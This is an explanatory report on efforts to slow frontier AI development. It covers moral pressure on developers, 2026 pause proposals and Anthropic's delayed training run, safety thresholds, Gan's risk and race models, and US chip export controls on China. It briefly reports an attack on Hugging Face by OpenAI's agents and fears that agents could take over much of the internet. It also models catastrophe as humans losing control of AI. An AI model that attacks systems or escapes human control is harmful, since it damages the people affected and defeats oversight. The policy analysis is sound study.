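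### Moral pressure on AI developers

AI companies escape most of these pressures. No ethics board has to approve a training run. Developers fund their research from revenue and investment, so the government can't stop it by withholding grants, as it could with recombinant DNA research. They can also profit from a discovery without publishing it, so journals have no power over them.

AI Impacts gives further reasons for doubt. The taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. An inspector can recognize a reactor under construction but may struggle to tell a data center training an AI model from one updating a search engine. A norm that prevents most violations may also be too weak if one very powerful AI system could do worldwide harm, whereas a single violation in embryo editing affected a few children and their descendants.

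AI Impacts still thinks that norms could make AI development safer, and suggests considering something like ethics boards for AI. Like medical ethics boards, such a board would probably be cautious because its members would take the blame for a disaster but not for a delay. But a government would first have to give it the power to reject projects, and medical research boards got that power only after a scandal.

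Disapproval from fellow researchers may be the hardest pressure for AI developers to ignore. Companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers, some of whom have called for restraint, and would struggle to carry out a project that most of them refused to join. This will become less of an obstacle as AI systems take over more of the research, unless those systems also refuse to take part.

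## Deliberate slowing by AI companies for safety

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, an American nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. None of the three companies announced a pause. Over the next six months, Google said it was training Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticized the letter, and OpenAI kept developing GPT-4.

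Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but he still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

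### Calls for restraint in 2026

In the summer of 2026, some leaders of AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Scientific American, Anthropic said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

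On July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories had far more power to slow AI than most of the 2023 signatories, but they asked for much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research in case the world needed them later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

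In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, October 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

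These resignations drew attention to the risks, but a large company loses little of its research labor when a few people leave. Their departure could even speed up development if they were the people most likely to object to a dangerous project.

Amodei wrote his September essay because of AI's growing role in AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

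Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other two steps depended on other companies and governments.

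Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all responded favorably within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Agreeing did not commit the four to any action. Competitors that jointly limit their output can also break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

That support didn't come. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending he needed permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders notes that Congress already had an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, but the House was about to vote instead on a bill about who pays for data centers' electrical equipment.

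### Amodei's November proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Each company would have to assess a model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test and audit the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to give evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

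A "speed limit" would apply to AI that helps build better AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The company's researchers could keep using its older models during the wait, which a government agency could lengthen. The remaining part of the law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

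Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. California's attorney general and a state senator have already introduced a bill with its own speed limits, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

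The waiting period would slow research without stopping it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates its effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If companies observed a 60–90-day wait from January 2027, the median delay would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The second delay can be longer than the wait because a late model starts helping to build its successor later, and the successor then has to wait too. Lifland warns that the estimates are very uncertain. He also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

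Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that a halt might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deny people great benefits. He also thinks that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't.

### Objections to Amodei's plan

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic already does some of what the law would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Yet the law would be a poor way to keep small competitors out, because it would exempt companies well behind the frontier and a 90-day wait would also hold back Anthropic's own research.

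Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also suspects that the rules would favor Anthropic, but he wants stronger government enforcement. In Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, he observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He mainly criticizes the use of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can restrain a bank because a government sends them and can fine it, whereas Anthropic chooses to let its evaluators in. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the engineers they worked beside, they might soon apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned as much, the money would probably come from people invested in the company.

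The November proposal would partly address Karpf's criticism by requiring evaluators and letting the government block training. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access or ignore their advice.

People who want a full stop think the plan is far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, not the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully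 inadequate" and doubts that it is worth leading the race to set an example.

Amodei and his critics who favor slowing AI for safety disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two of research is enough, a country with a modest lead can delay on its own without falling behind. If it takes a decade, no company or country has a long enough lead, and slowing down will fail without an international agreement.

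### Safety thresholds

The leading AI companies have written rules about when they would hold back a model. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar frameworks. Under these frameworks, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in more serious cases, before developing it further.

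The delay lasts only until the safeguards are ready, so a company that prepares them in advance may not have to wait. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for biological weapons. It had already built stricter security and filters, so it switched them on and released the model the same day. The policy seems to have made the model safer without delaying its release.

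Companies can also change these rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

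Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research had its first real test in November 2026. Under a 2025 version of the company's policy, a model would reach the highest such threshold if it led to two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average rate, in a single year. Expecting this acceleration was enough to meet the threshold. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

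Anthropic continued its research and completed its listing on November 19. It postponed its next training run almost three weeks after the filing, and Amodei described the postponement as voluntary. The threshold may have influenced him, but crossing it didn't automatically stop anything. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that judges its own progress can cross a threshold some time before it says so, even if it is trying to be honest.

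### How long companies have waited

Developers have held back finished models for safety several times, though usually for other reasons as well.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The largest version of GPT-2 | 9 months |
| Google, 2021–2023 | A chatbot based on its LaMDA model | Nearly 2 years |
| Anthropic, 2022–2023 | The first Claude | At least 6 months |
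| OpenAI, 2022–2023 | GPT-4, after its initial training | 7 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model for anyone to download | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, 2026–2027 | Initial training of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

Most of these release delays did little to slow research, because the companies kept working in the meantime. OpenAI spent part of the seven months before GPT-4's release making the model more useful as well as safer. Holding back products also gave a competitor of Google and Anthropic an opening. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both companies offered their own chatbots by the end of March 2023.

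Postponing a training run is much rarer. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behavior fits human intentions). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

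Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is probably this short because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, so they will start in January with better methods than they had in November. If the time horizon of the company's models had been doubling every 3.6 months, stopping all its research for six weeks would have meant missing a rise of about 30% in the horizon, compared with about 2% for three days of lost progress.

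*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training it. This wait is much shorter than six weeks, but it would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for every improvement. Lifland puts the median delay at about two weeks for automating AI research and four weeks for automating white-collar work. But according to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Sacks had a point in September, because Anthropic doesn't need anyone's permission to wait the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone.

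Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which will affect customers more than research. Dozens of technical staff have already left capability teams for safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior research leaders, are now moving. Because experienced researchers are so scarce, these moves may slow Anthropic more than either the held-back releases or the delayed training run.

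### Designs for slowing one developer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, compares several ways to slow a company other than Amodei's waiting period, using a mathematical model of a single developer. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer starts by using half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

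The speed of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

where F is the capability of the best model, K is total compute and x is the share used for capability research. Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the speed. The factor φ rises tenfold over the period, because better models are better at research.

The monthly risk of a catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is

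λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. S is safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the risk. Going more slowly doesn't change the total danger of the steps, and it adds months of exposure to the models in use. A slowdown therefore reduces risk mainly by giving safety researchers time to learn.

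Gan adjusted each rule so that the longest delay to any level of capability was one year, then tested the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | Reserve compute for customers and for safety, leaving little for capability research | Falls by 15 to 71 |
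| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research for a time and give its compute to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Lag | Use only older models for capability research | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would pass a limit | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |

The lag, which is close to Amodei's waiting period, does worse because it slows research most near the end, when progress is fastest, so the developer spends extra months with its most dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, a lag long enough to delay the developer by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for minimum compute shares. These figures are weak evidence about a wait of only 60 to 90 days, since the lag in Gan's example is 21 months.

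A pause delays AI progress by less time than the pause lasts. If a developer paused for a year at the start, its compute would quadruple in the meantime, so capability research would restart at twice its old speed. By Gan's equations, the developer would then complete the 18-month period's progress in about 23 months, including the pause, which is five months late. Minimum compute shares would make it 12 months late, because they cut capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and keep it there. A regulator that wanted a year's delay from a year's pause would also have to limit research afterwards.

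Gan studies a rule called *learn-then-replay*. The developer spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then carries out the postponed development at the original speed. With four times the compute, that development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, so most of the remainder can also go to safety.

A risk ceiling, unlike a pause or a minimum share, limits the danger and lets the delay vary. In Gan's main example, a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies causes a delay of one year. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that adopted the ceiling would therefore not know how much it was slowing AI progress.

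It also couldn't always guarantee both a low risk and a short delay. To meet the ceiling, the developer must make its final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research, which requires halving the risk 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule would meet the ceiling in that time.

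Learn-then-replay meets the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed example, but customers get no service for 30 months. No company that depends on revenue from its models would volunteer for that. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version that customers lose least from takes 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1% of the value of five years' service. Measured over two years, they lose about half the value.

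The numbers in the example, including the 18 months and the 75%, are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. Lower risks wouldn't change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan scales the ceiling down with them. It matters more that Gan assumes the developer obeys the rule and its compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule requires. In practice, a paused company might lose investors and buy fewer chips, which would slow it for longer than Gan's equations imply.

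Gan also assumes that someone can measure the monthly risk. Nobody can do that reliably yet, so a regulator would find it easier to enforce compute shares. The regulator would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both.

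## Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to limit the compute available to Chinese AI developers. Developers in most other countries could still buy chips, so the controls are the closest thing to a real test of how a cut in compute affects AI progress. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers can learn from American models, and nobody knows how good their own models would be if Nvidia had been free to sell to them.

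### What the rules cover

The controls cover AI chips, the machines that make them and the memory that supplies them with data. A company needs a license to ship these to China, even from another country if the product depends on American technology. Officials normally refuse licenses for the most powerful products, under a policy called *presumption of denial*.

Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print the finest layers of a chip in several passes with older equipment. This takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stack of memory chips beside the processor, supplies the model's numbers to the processor every time the model produces a word. A fast processor with too little HBM is idle much of the time.

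| Date | Change in American policy | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | H800, with slower links between chips |
| November 2023 | Slower links no longer exempt a chip | H20, far slower at calculation |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more machines | H20 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | None in practice |
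| July 2025 | Promise of licenses for the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside the 2022 rule, which applied only to chips with both fast calculation and fast links to other chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the 2023 rules as an attempt to close such loopholes. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for large chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

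The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, scores each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if it scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it. An exporter also has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and can send China at most half as many chips of that model as it ships to American customers.

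Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held most of the chips back to make China less dependent on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

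Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a data center that wasn't Chinese-owned could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. A rule of November 16, 2026 is meant to stop this. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centers abroad must now identify the users behind their Chinese customers. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need additional licenses. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026)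 reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them, so the rule's effect won't be visible before 2027.

Congress may make the policy harder for a president to relax. In early December a Senate committee chairman agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the three would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

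### The gap in compute

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and chip specifications to estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 would therefore have the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million.

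The gap between China's biggest AI data center and the world's biggest will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028. But it also finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site will be more than four times as powerful by early 2028 as the largest is now, and Horinger will have less than 3% of its computing power. The building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that each has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

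An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's computing capacity. China's import limits may now be denying its developers as much compute as some US export controls do.

A comparison of single sites can't show how much compute China has in total. Nobody outside the country has a reliable count, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington won't get one without a system for identifying the customers who use American chips.

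Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces roughly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028, Chinese memory production should cut Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply to 11 times, but Nvidia's better processors should raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving it with about 99 times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

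### The gap in capability

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. In the spring, CAISI (2026), a US government center that tests AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

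The estimates differ partly because companies release models only every few months. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a new Chinese model usually scores between two American models, so its apparent lag depends on which one it is compared with. Fitting a smooth line through each country's scores avoids having to choose between them. The best current estimate is probably seven or eight months, since it comes from two organizations that compared many test results and didn't build any of the models. But it covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

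Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead over China in test scores at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a gap of a few percent can take months to close on a test where good models all score close together.

A constant lag also becomes more serious as progress speeds up. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, a leader seven months ahead could do tasks twice as long as its rival could. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the same lead allows tasks nearly four times as long.

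### Why less compute has cost China only months

Frontier developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold each year. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, according to an estimate Barnett cites. Together, these trends increase the leaders' effective training compute about 13.5-fold each year. A follower with the same methods but a fourteenth of the compute, roughly the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, would therefore be about a year behind. Chinese developers seem to have done somewhat better than that, though the compute they use in each training run matters more than the size of any one site.

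One reason is that Chinese companies use compute efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly a tenth of the compute Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 matched or beat it on most tests. V3 uses only about 5% of its parameters to process each piece of text, which saves a lot of computation. Chinese companies also save compute when they serve customers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* mentions that they process many requests together and use separate chips for reading a question and for writing the answer.

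DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Export controls don't remove chips already in China, so developers there had years of use left in the ones they bought before each rule took effect.

Smugglers have supplied more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those were H100s, they would have more computing power than Horinger has now. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Johnson says reportedly made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and officials suspect it diverted some of the chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, which may be another way around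 the controls.

Chinese developers can use methods from published research, which no export rule covers. Of the 17 innovations Barnett listed in DeepSeek-V3, only 5 came from DeepSeek, and even that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett concludes that American controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for the experiments. That conclusion depends on counting published successes and is less convincing for the newest methods, which American companies mostly keep secret.

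### Distillation

Developers can also learn from a rival's model without seeing how it works. In *distillation*, they train a smaller "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. The compute-intensive reasoning ran once on OpenAI's chips, and the Chinese researchers could then reuse the results as often as they liked.

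In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had warned at talks in Chengdu in July that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

Chinese officials at the talks defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but they made no specific commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers in other countries do it too. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

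The more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they can't show how many months of the gap it has closed. Chinese developers would also need good methods and a lot of compute to train a strong student model, so even if Washington's explanation is partly right, the Chinese engineering is still real.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too much end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It can help developers catch up with the leading models but not surpass them. A cut in compute as severe as China's would therefore probably slow OpenAI or Anthropic more than it has slowed Chinese developers, because neither company has a stronger model to copy.

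### Whether the controls will matter more later

Supporters of the controls expect the main effect to come later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will get worse, because the compute its developers need is growing exponentially and Huawei can't keep up. It calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Old chips and borrowed methods also help less if developers need a lot of compute to run AI systems that do research. The council's article on DeepSeek V4 suggests that the American lead may already be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their development.

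There is some evidence that using Chinese chips has slowed training. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. In *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. But Chinese models' average lag of seven months since 2023 doesn't yet show a large, lasting effect from the export controls. If supporters of the controls are right, the lag should lengthen as American data centers grow, provided the new rule on rented chips works.

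Critics reply that the controls have helped China build its own chip industry. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their orders pay for better chips and software. James found that by August 2026 Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market and the H200 had arrived too late. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

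China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022. Banning chip sales probably sped up its industry by guaranteeing it buyers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines and memory has slowed it down by limiting how many chips it can make. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* relays a 2025 claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with an output about 1/200 of Nvidia's. Huawei's main plan for making up for the missing machines is to stack circuits vertically, but it doesn't expect to release its first such chip until 2030.

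## Competition between states and agreements to halt

If American developers stopped work tomorrow, the frontier would pause only until a Chinese developer, now seven or eight months behind, caught up. A government that expects this has a good reason not to stop its own developers, and a company can reason the same way about its domestic competitors. A constraint would have to cover every country with a serious developer to slow the frontier for long, and no agreement between states yet limits AI development.

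### Why competitors hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

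Suppose no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

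s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everybody's ability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Information about rivals' progress does too, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Inspectors who told each government about the other's progress, without limiting what either could do, might therefore make a race more dangerous. However, nobody can measure µ or e for real countries, and each team in the model makes only one decision.

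*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of a single developer to three companies. Each gains a commercial prize if it finishes first, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, so each company considers only part of the risk it creates. When they race, the companies take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, the same as the single developer at full speed. They take 69 months under a common rule chosen to give the three the best joint result.

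Because Gan chose the strength of competition to produce the 18-month figure, the model is more useful for showing how much of the hurry comes from competition for the prize. In the model, removing that competition closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 69% if racing carries a 25% risk.

A company that adopts the common pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. According to Gan, the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race either, since it lets companies choose how much compute they use for research. The companies would slow to the common pace if each published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice they would withhold some findings, and foreign developers would read what they published.

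### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy.

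For example, suppose the follower is 6 units behind and initially advances 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader stops, after six months the follower still has about 1.9 units to go and is moving at less than half its initial speed. It catches up after about 12 months, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed.

Gan's main example also has the follower catching up in 12 months, but that figure is an assumption suggested by the AI Futures Project. Gan used it to calculate that copying would have to account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share for China. A follower with as much compute as the leader would do more of its own research and catch up in 4.4 months, so export controls could give a leader more time after it stops.

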